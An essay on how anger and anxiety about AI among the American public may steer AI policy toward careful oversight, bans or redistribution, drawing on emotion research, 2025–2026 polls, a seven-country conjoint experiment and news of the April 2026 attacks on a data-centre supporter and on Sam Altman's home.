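# How public anger and anxiety about AI shape the politics of safety regulation

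## What anger and anxiety are, and the three outcomes they might lead to

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is mostly negative and has become more negative since 2021. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys of US adults, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey of June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% more excited than concerned. Five years earlier, the ratio of mostly concerned to mostly excited adults was about two to one.

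It is less clear what these people want government to do. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, but regulation can mean many different things. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that about eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and about eight in ten want it to make protecting American workers a priority. Most people must therefore want both, and we can't tell from their answers which they would give up first. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most people also oppose more data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Many voters can't simply take their view from a party either, since 39% of Labow's respondents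 trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Public dislike of AI could lead to careful safety oversight, a blunt backlash against the technology and the companies that make it, or demands to share the money it generates. One way to forecast the outcome is to ask whether people are anxious or angry. "Concerned" can describe both someone who lies awake worrying about AI and someone who is furious about it, but political psychologists have found that anxiety and anger can lead citizens to respond differently.

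### How the two emotions differ

An appraisal is a quick judgement of who caused a situation, how certain it is and who controls it. Appraisal theories hold that this judgement determines which emotion follows, so two people can feel different things about the same event. In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional episodes and rate them on six dimensions of appraisal. Lerner and Keltner (2000) used those ratings in *Beyond valence* to compare anger with fear. The two emotions are equally unpleasant but differ on many of the other dimensions.

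| Appraisal | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | Low | Low |
| Certainty: do events seem predictable and comprehensible? | High | Low |
| Control: do people, rather than circumstances, seem to bring events about? | High | Low |
| Responsibility: does someone else seem responsible? | High | Medium |

Anger arises when people judge that a harm is someone's fault and can be corrected. It prompts them to confront whoever they blame. Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, describe an urge to "move against" a person or an obstacle and to restore things to how they were before the offence. Roseman (2025), in *An Emotion System Theory to address gaps in Affective Intelligence Theory*, says the goal of anger is to compel another person to act, by harming them if necessary.

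Anxiety arises when people judge a threat to be uncertain and hard to control. Anxious people try to get to safety, and depending on the danger, they may study the risk, keep away from it, hide, or freeze. Some psychologists separate anxiety from fear, but the research most relevant to politics usually treats them as one emotion. Lerner and Keltner's measure of fear, for example, combined a questionnaire about frightening things, such as snakes and enclosed places, with a standard anxiety scale.

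"Control" has two meanings in this literature. In the table, it refers to whether human beings caused the event. For Roseman, it refers to whether the person feeling the emotion has any power over the situation, and anger requires a fair amount of that power. Someone who blames AI companies but sees no way to affect them therefore meets the condition of human cause but lacks the power that Roseman's account requires for anger.

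### Two theories of what the emotions do

The political scientists George Marcus, W. Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed affective intelligence theory. Marcus (2017) recalls that it grew out of impatience with a long argument over whether American voters were competent, in which both sides treated emotion as opposed to reason. Drawing on neuroscience, the three proposed that the brain constantly makes several appraisals before conscious awareness. One tracks whether familiar habits are working and produces enthusiasm, another detects the unfamiliar and produces fear, and a third detects violations of norms and produces anger.

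In an essay for the SSRC, the Social Science Research Council, Marcus stated what follows for fear and anger as four hypotheses:

1. Rising fear marks a departure from what people expect. It prompts an open search for information, for other courses of action and for new coalitions, and it makes people less willing to take aggressive risks.
2. Rising anger marks a threat to core values and practices. It stiffens people against contrary information and increases support for leaders and parties that present themselves as strong defenders of the community.
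3. Rising fear weakens the influence of existing loyalties, such as party and ideology.
4. Rising anger strengthens that influence.

The theory implies that an anxious Republican or Democrat would read up on an AI bill and might cross party lines, while an angry one would fall back on existing convictions. Marcus adds that anxious people become more willing to compromise. Any hope that public worry will produce sensible AI rules depends heavily on the first and third hypotheses, which psychologists dispute. Roseman argues that surprise, rather than fear, opens people to new information, and that frightened people search mainly for threats and ways to escape them. If Roseman is right, a frightened public would look for protection from AI without necessarily learning much about it.

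In appraisal-tendency theory, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argue that an emotion's appraisal carries over to later judgements, even about unrelated things. On this account, a frightened person keeps seeing uncertainty and lack of control and so estimates risks as high, while an angry person keeps seeing certainty and human control and so estimates them as low.

In a small first test, Lerner and Keltner measured how prone 97 undergraduates were to fear and to anger. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they asked the students to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of twelve causes, including strokes and floods, given that car accidents killed 50,000. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and students more prone to anger gave lower ones. Neither effect was far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = 2.39 for fear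 and −2.00 for anger, where the threshold is about 2 in either direction). Lerner and Keltner acknowledged that a third factor might explain the result; fearful people might, for instance, have lived through more danger. Their follow-up, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), partly addressed this concern by inducing the emotions experimentally and finding the same opposite effects. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found them again in a national sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

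Lerner and Tiedens point out that angry people's optimism concerns their own prospects. In one experiment, angry participants expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad participants did. Someone furious with AI companies may therefore expect AI to do a great deal of harm, but feel sure that they personally will come through it.

The carry-over of anger from one situation to another also has limits. Lerner and Keltner describe an experiment in which anger at a crime made people more punitive towards defendants in unrelated cases, but only when the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. In another experiment, anger carried over less among people who expected to have to justify their judgements. If the same holds for AI, a visible penalty for one company might reduce anger at the others, though fictional court cases differ greatly from technology policy.

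Both theories reject the older view that all bad feelings push judgement in the same direction. Both link fear to uncertainty and predict that angry people will be surer of themselves and think less carefully. They differ on what causes anger. Marcus thinks a breach of norms is enough, whereas Lerner and Keltner think someone must be responsible. For example, if it became normal to let a chatbot write letters of condolence, many people would find this offensive. They should be angry on Marcus's account, but on Lerner and Keltner's they would also need someone to blame, and when a custom spreads gradually, no one is obviously responsible.

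The theories also explain different things. Marcus's mainly explains whether citizens look for information and stay loyal to their side, whereas Lerner and Keltner's explains how people estimate risk and place blame. Evidence for one theory is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, an experiment could show that frightened people overestimate the dangers of AI without showing whether they had read anything about it.

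### One incident, two readings

A made-up case shows how the appraisals work. A hospital lets an AI agent, a program that can use other software to carry out tasks on its own, tidy up its patient records. One night the agent merges the files of patients with similar names. By morning the medication lists are wrong, and surgeons postpone a day's operations while staff rebuild the records from paper.

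In the first news reports, nobody can explain the failure. The agent had worked for months without trouble, its maker cannot promise that the fault will not recur, and dozens of other hospitals use the same product. Certainty and control are both low. Responsibility is hard to assign because the hospital, the maker and the people who configured the agent all contributed. A reader who sees an unpredictable system in these reports should feel anxious and want above all to be safe from a repeat. That reader would naturally demand an investigation, tests before any agent can alter a medical record, mandatory reporting of such failures, and perhaps a halt to the use of these agents in hospitals until someone understands what went wrong.

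A week later a newspaper prints an internal message showing that engineers had found the fault and a manager had released the product anyway to meet a sales deadline. The damage to the records has not changed, but readers now know what caused it and who could have prevented it. Seeing that the firm cut corners is likely to make them angry, and they will want action against it, such as fines, prosecution, the loss of its hospital contracts or a ban on its products. If it then emerged that the hospital had dismissed the clerks who used to check the records, people might instead become angry about money and ask who had kept the clerks' wages.

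Whether people are anxious or angry does not determine what regulation they will demand. Anxious people might want every AI product removed from every hospital, including the ones that work well, while angry people might be satisfied with a well-targeted law that makes companies pay for harm from faults they knew about.

Experiments support what this example says about anger better than what it says about anxiety. *Feeling within reason* (Rebasso 2023) reports two survey experiments with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. Participants read short information sheets about political issues. The sheets varied at random in whether they presented the problem as certain, how much control they suggested people had over it, and whether they made clear who was responsible. Participants reported more anger when responsibility was clear and, in one of the two experiments, when certainty was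 high. No description reliably produced anxiety, though it seemed to go with issues in which responsibility was ambiguous.

*The limits of appraisals theory for political emotions* (2026) reports two surveys in which Americans recalled an emotional experience, either political or from life in general, named the emotion, and rated the event on 18 appraisals. Statistical models identified the emotion from the ratings with high accuracy in the general cases, but they did consistently worse on negative emotions in the political cases, because anger, anxiety, despair and guilt had overlapping profiles. In a similar earlier analysis, Rebasso found that all four political emotions came with the appraisals that theory assigns to anger. People who tell a pollster that AI makes them anxious may therefore also be blaming somebody, and the emotion word they choose is a weak guide to what they will ask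 for.

### The three outcomes

Careful oversight means rules that fit identified risks, that a competent body checks, and that lawmakers can revise as they learn more. Blunt backlash means bans, punishments or obstruction aimed at AI or its makers with little regard for which risks they reduce. Redistribution means measures that move money or bargaining power from those who gain from AI to those who lose from it, such as taxes, dividends and job protection.

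Careful oversight differs from backlash in how well a measure fits a risk, not in how strict it is. After the hospital incident, a complete ban on agents that can overwrite patient records would be very strict, but it would count as careful oversight if it lasted only until an independent tester showed that staff could reverse every change. A small fine on every company that sells any AI product would be backlash, even though it is mild, because it would do nothing to protect patient records.

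For the same reason, a pause in AI development, or even a ban, can be a considered position. Its advocates argue that it is proportionate to catastrophic risk. If a failure could kill enormous numbers of people and nobody could undo it, rules that improve after each accident would come too late, so development should stop until someone can show that the systems are safe. Critics can reply that the risk is smaller than that, or that a halt in one country would not reduce it while others carry on. These are disagreements about whether the measure is proportionate, and classifying every ban as backlash ignores them. The worry behind the proposal is also common. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. But in the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*,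 Americans overall wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

Some measures are hard to classify, and real laws will often mix the types. A town that refuses a data centre because it would strain the local water supply has matched its rule to a risk, but the risk is to water, and the refusal does little for AI safety. If the town refuses in order to hurt AI companies, that is backlash. A tax on AI companies is redistribution if the revenue goes to people who have lost work, but it looks more like punishment if lawmakers set the rate without considering how much it will raise or whom it will help.

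The classification of a measure does not depend on its supporters' mood. If angry support were enough to make a law a backlash, the claim that anger leads to backlash would be true by definition, and no poll or experiment could count against it.

### Why a feeling and a policy view can go together

Psychologists call an emotion integral when it comes from the thing a person is judging, as when someone angry at AI companies decides whether to fine them, and incidental when it comes from something unrelated, such as a sad film or a stressful exam. Lerner and Keltner built their theory around incidental emotion, which is convenient in a laboratory because if an unrelated film makes people angry and they then want harsher penalties, nothing they learned from the film can explain the change. But most feeling about AI policy is presumably integral, so the feeling and the policy view may both come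 from one belief. A person who thinks that a company knowingly released a faulty product has reason both to be angry and to want a fine, and might want the fine just as much when calm.

Opposition to AI can also cause anger. Someone who has opposed AI for years, for religious reasons or out of loyalty to a trade union, may get angry at each new incident. Lerner and Tiedens describe a loop in which anger leads people to blame others more, and blaming others makes them angrier. Even a researcher who follows the same people over time may therefore struggle to find where the loop began.

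Angry people are often anxious too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two emotions. Among Lerner and Keltner's students, the correlation between the two tendencies was 0.48, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Marcus's essay for the SSRC gives an example from the French elections that followed the Paris terror attacks of November 2015. When Marcus and colleagues accounted for both emotions, greater fear went with less support for the far-right Front National, and greater anger with more. Before they accounted for anger, more fearful voters had seemed more likely to support the party, in line with the familiar idea that fear feeds the far right. The French result may not carry over to AI, because terrorism has an obvious enemy and AI does not. But a pollster who asks people only how worried they are about AI will still attribute some of the effects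 of anger to worry.

Experiments can settle the direction of cause because the researcher decides who gets angry. But when the anger is about AI itself, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the information that provoked it. If people who read an article about a company that hid a fault then favour heavier fines than people who read something else, the cause could be their anger or what they learned about the company.

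## The case that public worry will lead to careful safety oversight

The most hopeful forecast is that public worry about AI will produce well-made rules. It rests on three premises:

1. People who dislike AI are mainly worried about it, and angry only in second place.
2. Worried people look for information and accept the remedies that experts recommend.
3. Politicians respond to a demand when it is widespread and comes from voters of both parties.

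If all three premises hold, lawmakers who want to please the public should choose careful oversight. The second premise applies Marcus's hypotheses about fear to AI. The third is a claim about politics and could be true regardless of how voters feel.

### Who makes the argument

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the political part of the case in *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025). At the time, President Trump had repealed Joe Biden's executive order limiting how federal agencies used AI, and Congress was considering a bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. West argued that public opinion could reverse many of the technology industry's gains in Washington, as he thinks it did with cars, television and the internet. In his account, enthusiasts promote a new technology, problems accumulate, the public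 calls for intervention, and policymakers typically respond by "introducing new oversight and regulations based on documented evidence". He therefore expects the backlash to end in something close to careful oversight.

West writes of doubts and concerns without separating anxiety from anger, so his argument could hold even if the psychologists are wrong about both emotions. But it doesn't explain why an anxious or angry public would accept rules based on evidence. The second premise gives a reason, which is that anxious people want to be safe and so should care whether a rule works.

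Campaigners make similar arguments from polls. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 likely voters in selected House districts. In it, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says voters across the political spectrum are deeply concerned and want lawmakers to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Want Regulation or Prohibition of Superhuman AI* interprets its own survey as showing a preference for strong, independent oversight. Both groups want more regulation, so they have a motive to read public opinion this way.

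Public worry might also make AI safer without much legislation. An engineer who sees a dangerous shortcut is more likely to report it if she expects the public to take her side. Companies that fear for their reputations make safety promises that investors and campaigners can hold them to. Town councils and state attorneys general can slow a company down even when Congress does nothing. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised to slow development of the most advanced models after security breaches by AI agents raised fears of a catastrophe. Public worry may have contributed to that promise, though Amodei may have been responding more to his own. Public pressure also falls on harmless and dangerous uses of AI alike, so it is more likely to slow AI down than to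 produce careful oversight.

### What kind of regulation people say they want

Support for more regulation extends to people who like AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that most Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) supported it, as did 57% of people who say they love the technology. Overall support had risen six points since December 2025. People who love AI presumably don't want the government to ban it, so at least some of the support must be for rules that let the technology continue.

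Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed this. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September 2026. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. According to Claims Journal, 81% also put safety before innovation, but 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and it is unclear which they would put first.

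The AP-NORC survey that Labow describes took place in the same week. In it, 2,140 adults rated how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the large majorities for human control and protecting workers had called those goals "extremely" or "very" important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on control, workers and innovation, but differed on the environment and on competition with other countries.

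*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that most wanted to penalise AI companies for harms as well as regulate them. Such penalties would count as careful oversight only if they discouraged a specific danger.

Few pollsters have made people choose between careful rules and a ban. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did so with 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. But the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Similarly, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. This suggests that many voters would accept a ban only if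 they couldn't have moderate rules, and that a legislature that blocks such rules could increase support for a ban.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the ban as lasting only until research proved the systems safe, so the ban could itself count as careful oversight. The guardrails it described for data centres included job protections such as retraining, so some people may have chosen them for economic reasons.

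### The objection that agreement is cheap

People can tell a pollster that they want more regulation without giving anything up, because the question doesn't mention taxes, higher prices or lost jobs. Someone who has never thought about AI policy can also say yes just to be agreeable. Polls have found that almost half of American adults favour banning factory farming, though most of them still buy its products. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found a similar gap among 3,008 registered voters. Of these, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

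People may not even be thinking of the same technology. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, researchers asked 500 American adults the questions from an earlier poll, used AI-assisted interviews to learn what they had in mind, and found that they were judging different things. This would help explain why Americans were evenly split when the polling firm Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, but far more concerned than excited when Pew asked about AI in general.

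Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" probably doesn't answer the objection. It presents a slowdown as a drawback of the standards, but 64% of adults in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast, and most of them would presumably count a slowdown as a benefit. To find out what people prefer, a researcher has to make them choose between two things they might want.

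### An experiment that forces trade-offs

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between pairs of made-up options whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
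- **Rule-maker:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

This gives eight possible designs. Each participant read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then saw three pairs of designs for each area, nine in all. One pair might set a safety rule written by technology firms against an innovation rule written by the government, so a participant who wanted both safety and government control would have to choose between them.

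Because chance decides which features appear together, the influence of the other features averages out. The effect of a safety purpose is

E[Y | safety] − E[Y | innovation],

where Y is 1 if the participant chose the proposal and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is how often people chose safety proposals minus how often they chose innovation proposals. A yes-or-no poll about "government safety standards" can't separate the appeal of safety from the appeal of government, but a conjoint can. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates, in percentage points, were as follows.

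| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features, though in India and China its effect fell just short of statistical significance. The figures understate how often safety won when the two proposals had different purposes, because about 43% of pairs had the same purpose and so could not favour either one. For the overall effect to be 12.5 points, safety must have won by about 22 points in the other 57% of pairs, or roughly 61% to 39%. The same calculation for the United States gives about 65% to 35%.

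The objection is therefore partly right. When Americans had to choose, the majority for safety was much smaller than the 86% to 9% that Quinnipiac found for safety standards, although the two questions differ in more than format. But a majority still chose safety, which we would not expect if people had only been agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed.

Participants probably made some of their choices without much thought. They picked whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, an advantage of 11.6 points, which is almost as large as the effect of safety. This doesn't bias the results, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often. About 39% of participants also failed a check on whether they had read a question to the end, but those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

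The experiment gives the second premise mixed support. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, which fits the theory that anxiety comes from uncertainty and makes people want protection. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured beliefs about AI, not emotions. People who found AI unpredictable were also very slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation at all (a correlation of −0.07). Participants who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation and of governments writing the rules, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same as other people's. If worry leads people to read about AI, what they learn may affect whom they want as a regulator more than how much they value safety.

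Lundgren and Tallberg also did not offer participants a ban, a fine or a payment to displaced workers, so the experiment can't show that people prefer careful oversight to backlash or redistribution. A "safety" proposal did not specify how it would protect anyone, so someone who wanted the police to stop using AI altogether could reasonably have chosen it. Giving up "innovation" may also have felt like a small sacrifice, since only about half of Americans in the AP-NORC survey rated it as highly important. In a harder test, choosing safety would mean accepting a personal loss, such as higher prices or a longer wait for new medical treatments.

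### Who would regulate, and whether politicians will listen

Careful oversight needs a regulator that people trust. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first, with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. This gives some support to the idea that worried people accept expert remedies, but more than half did not pick the experts, although they could pick three bodies, and 17% trusted nobody on the list.

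Trust in the government is low. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reported that majorities in every age group held this doubt. In an earlier Fox News poll, men and older voters preferred that Congress take charge of AI, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself. Distrust could lead people who want oversight to demand a ban instead, because safety standards work only if someone competent and honest tests the systems, while a ban leaves less to the regulator's judgement.

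The agreement between the parties also has limits. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens. Majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. When respondents were asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump, the partisan gap was smaller on AI regulation than on any other issue, but it was still 65 points, compared with 75 on immigration. Voters who agree about a policy may stop agreeing once one party's leader adopts it.

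For now, neither party has much advantage on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21% trusted the Republicans more. A party could try to win over the undecided with a good safety law, but voters who trust neither side may not believe its promises or reward it for keeping them.

Politicians can also respond to public demand by doing less than voters asked for. On 29 September 2026, the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, Trump announced an agreement under which the AI industry would oversee its own safety. Claims Journal reports that the companies accepted third-party assessments of their models and stricter internal controls, but that these measures were voluntary and took the place of new federal rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary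 review by 65% to 22%.

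## The case that anger will lead to bans and attacks on the industry

A more pessimistic forecast is that angry voters will back bans on AI. Angry people want to stop whoever they think has wronged them, and the simplest way to stop an AI company is to ban its products. If a politician offers a ban, these voters may not wait for safety standards that take years to write. Worry is still more common than anger, but anger is growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans call themselves worried about AI. In August 2026, 30% called themselves angry about it, up from 19% less than two years earlier.

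### Why AI companies are easy to blame

In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". People who hold it think that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on the public so that they can lay off workers and watch everyone more closely. They don't much care whether a chatbot is useful or a driverless taxi is safer than a human driver. Better products and stricter safety tests would do little to win them over, because billionaires would still own the technology and it might still replace workers.

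Many Americans distrusted the rich and powerful before they had an opinion on AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people in which 64% said things in America are rigged for the elite, including 41% of Trump voters. The AI industry has unusually few people at the top. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes The Economist's question, "Five men control AI. Who controls them?", and describes senators from opposite ends of the political spectrum attacking the power of a few technology firms.

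Sun adds that many people she talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech", although the two companies take different positions on policy. A company that behaves well may therefore get little credit for it, which weakens its reason to behave well.

According to Roseman, blame produces anger only in people who have some power over the situation, and most people have none over AI. Sun points out that most people don't know anyone who works at an AI company, so they use whatever leverage they can find. They have some over a proposed data centre, because a local council has to approve it and residents can attend the meeting. Sun's friends in the industry complain that blocking data centres only moves construction to other countries. She thinks they are probably right, but that this matters little to people who have no other way to object.

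### Why the demand might be a ban

A 2026 essay on the blog *Artificial Debates*, by a writer from Hungary, argues that most forecasters underestimate the backlash because they assume citizens will ask for regulation and sensible policymakers will provide it. The writer instead expects an opportunistic political force to notice how unpopular AI is and build a professional movement around the message "ban it".

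According to the essay, a promise to stop companies from taking people's jobs is easier to sell than a retraining programme, just as "build a wall" was easier to sell than a managed immigration policy. It also says that a ban would meet little resistance. In the British research it cites, 97% of "Alarmed Populists" and 83% of "Disengaged Traditionalists" are concerned about AI, and these two groups of voters make up 45% of the population. Even in the group friendliest to AI, slightly more people are concerned than excited, and few would go to a town hall to defend a data centre. The industry has told the public that AI may take their jobs and even threaten humanity, but has never given them a good explanation of why anyone is building it.

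The essay's historical example is Prohibition. The United States banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many people liked it, so it could presumably ban a technology that most people don't think they need. But by the essay's account, about half of Americans now use AI, and they might object to losing it.

Politicians have a reason to attack AI companies. *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?*, published in The New Republic in November 2025, calls the industry a "perfect wedge issue" for Democrats. In *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America*, Lissner (2026) predicts furious political battles over the gap between the industry's promises and ordinary life. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that AI populism increased support for Democrats more than any other topic.

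It is less clear whether these politicians would ask for a ban. Blue Rose Research's sample script promises to give a new job to anyone who loses one to AI and to make the companies pay. Sun has noticed that people in Washington use AI to argue for whatever they already wanted. For Senator Bernie Sanders, that is public health insurance and a tax on billionaires, and for the Pentagon, it is more control over private companies. Anger at AI could therefore lead to laws that neither ban it nor do much about its risks.

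### How many voters want a ban

The claim that about 40% of US voters want to ban AI from most industries appears to come from the poll in which Jain found that few voters ranked AI among their top issues. If so, the claim is misleading because, as The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code* explains, pollsters asked about one profession at a time, and about a ban on using AI to replace human workers. An accountant could presumably still use AI under such a ban, as long as nobody lost a job to it.

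Voters supported the ban for software engineering by 44% to 41% and split evenly on manufacturing, at 44% each. Jain reports that they opposed it in most other industries, by more than ten points for many professions. Adults under 30 were on average 9.5 points more likely to support a ban than those aged 45 to 64, perhaps because they have more of their careers ahead of them.

These bans would protect jobs, so they are closer to redistribution than to an attack on the industry. They may also be easier to pass for professions outside technology. The Argument notes that technology workers are among the most likely to expect AI to help their careers, so voters were defending people who had mostly not asked for protection. Teachers or lawyers might ask for it, and they have unions, licensing rules and lobbyists.

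Polls about stopping AI development itself produce higher figures, but many people who support a pause would also accept regulation. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it is safe. Those shares total well over 100%, so at least a third supported both. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of likely voters wanted companies to hold off on building AI smarter than humans until they had shown that people could control it. But only about a fifth had preferred a ban to safety standards.

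A fifth of voters can still win a low-turnout local election if they care more than everyone else. Few voters care that much about AI now. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th out of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. Jain thinks this could change quickly in a crisis. He compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it.

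### Angry people can be right

Calling all this a backlash may be unfair to the people who are angry. Someone angry that a company hid a dangerous fault understands the situation better than someone who is calm because they never heard about it.

The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) gives some real grounds for anger. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund so that all Americans could share in the growth from AI. At the same time, OpenAI's president had given millions to a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, and the company was backing an Illinois bill to shield it from liability for large-scale harms. Microsoft promised to subsidise electricity rates and limit water use near its data centres, but it set up no independent check on whether it did. Angry voters may conclude that voluntary commitments are not enough, as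 many calm experts have.

People who want a ban may have thought it through. Governments banned chemical weapons and human cloning because they judged them too dangerous or wrong to allow. One way to tell a considered ban from a blunt one is to ask whether its supporters would lift it once the danger had been dealt with. The AI Policy Institute's question about data centres came close to this test, and support for a local ban fell by a third when the alternative included safeguards. Some people who still wanted the ban may have had reasons that the safeguards did not address, such as noise.

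But people can correctly identify who did wrong and still choose a remedy that doesn't fix the problem. Blocking a data centre may cost a company money, but it doesn't make the company disclose a fault in its model.

### Moral stigma as a substitute for law

Public anger could also slow AI down without any new law. In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that people treat harmful things as evil in order to limit their spread, and that they might come to treat AI research this way. He expected mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI such as deepfake pornography, or AI-assisted violence to set this off. The stigma would then affect research through four channels:

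- **Talent:** AI researchers are used to high status and could easily find other well-paid technical work, so many would leave if friends and family thought their jobs were shameful.
- **Money:** Investors who avoid tobacco or weapons would avoid AI too. A large company could lose investors because it owned one stigmatised AI laboratory, and might sell or close the laboratory to save the rest of the business.
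- **Suppliers:** Chip makers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would refuse to work with AI companies for fear of sharing the stigma.
- **Law:** Bans would be easier to pass and enforce. Miller points out that governments banned chemical weapons after the public had come to see them as horrifying, and that some American states legalised cannabis as the stigma around it faded.

Miller took no position in his essay on whether such a backlash would be good, but in the discussion below it he hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, though not so much that anyone got hurt. He considers violence counterproductive because it takes away activists' moral advantage.

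Others fear the outcome that Miller hopes for. The Economist warned in 2026 about the downsides of throttling AI, and stigma would be a particularly indiscriminate way to do it. A law can exempt a program that detects tumours, but people who regard all AI research as evil are unlikely to make exceptions. The researchers who care most about what others think might also quit first, leaving the field increasingly to those who don't care. Miller could answer that if AI might kill everyone, losing some useful products is justified.

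A larger doubt is that stigma may be too weak to deprive the AI industry of investors and staff. Tobacco, gambling and weapons companies have been stigmatized for decades and still find both. Stigma in one country could also drive researchers to another, which is why Miller's argument requires it to spread around the world. Three years after he wrote, the public had become more hostile to AI, but The New Republic still described an industry seeking hundreds of billions of dollars in further investment.

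### The attacks of April 2026

The New Republic reports that on 7 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data centre. His eight-year-old son was in the house. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Three days later, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside the company's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that within 48 hours officers also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to Moreno-Gama, for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. None of the attacks injured anyone.

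The best evidence of motive comes from the firebombing case, though it rests on reports about a suspect rather than a trial. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of AI executives. The New Republic reports that it warned of an existential threat from AI and called for killing the heads of AI companies. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development and condemned the attack.

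In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that new details about the suspect's mental health emerged when he appeared in court in July.

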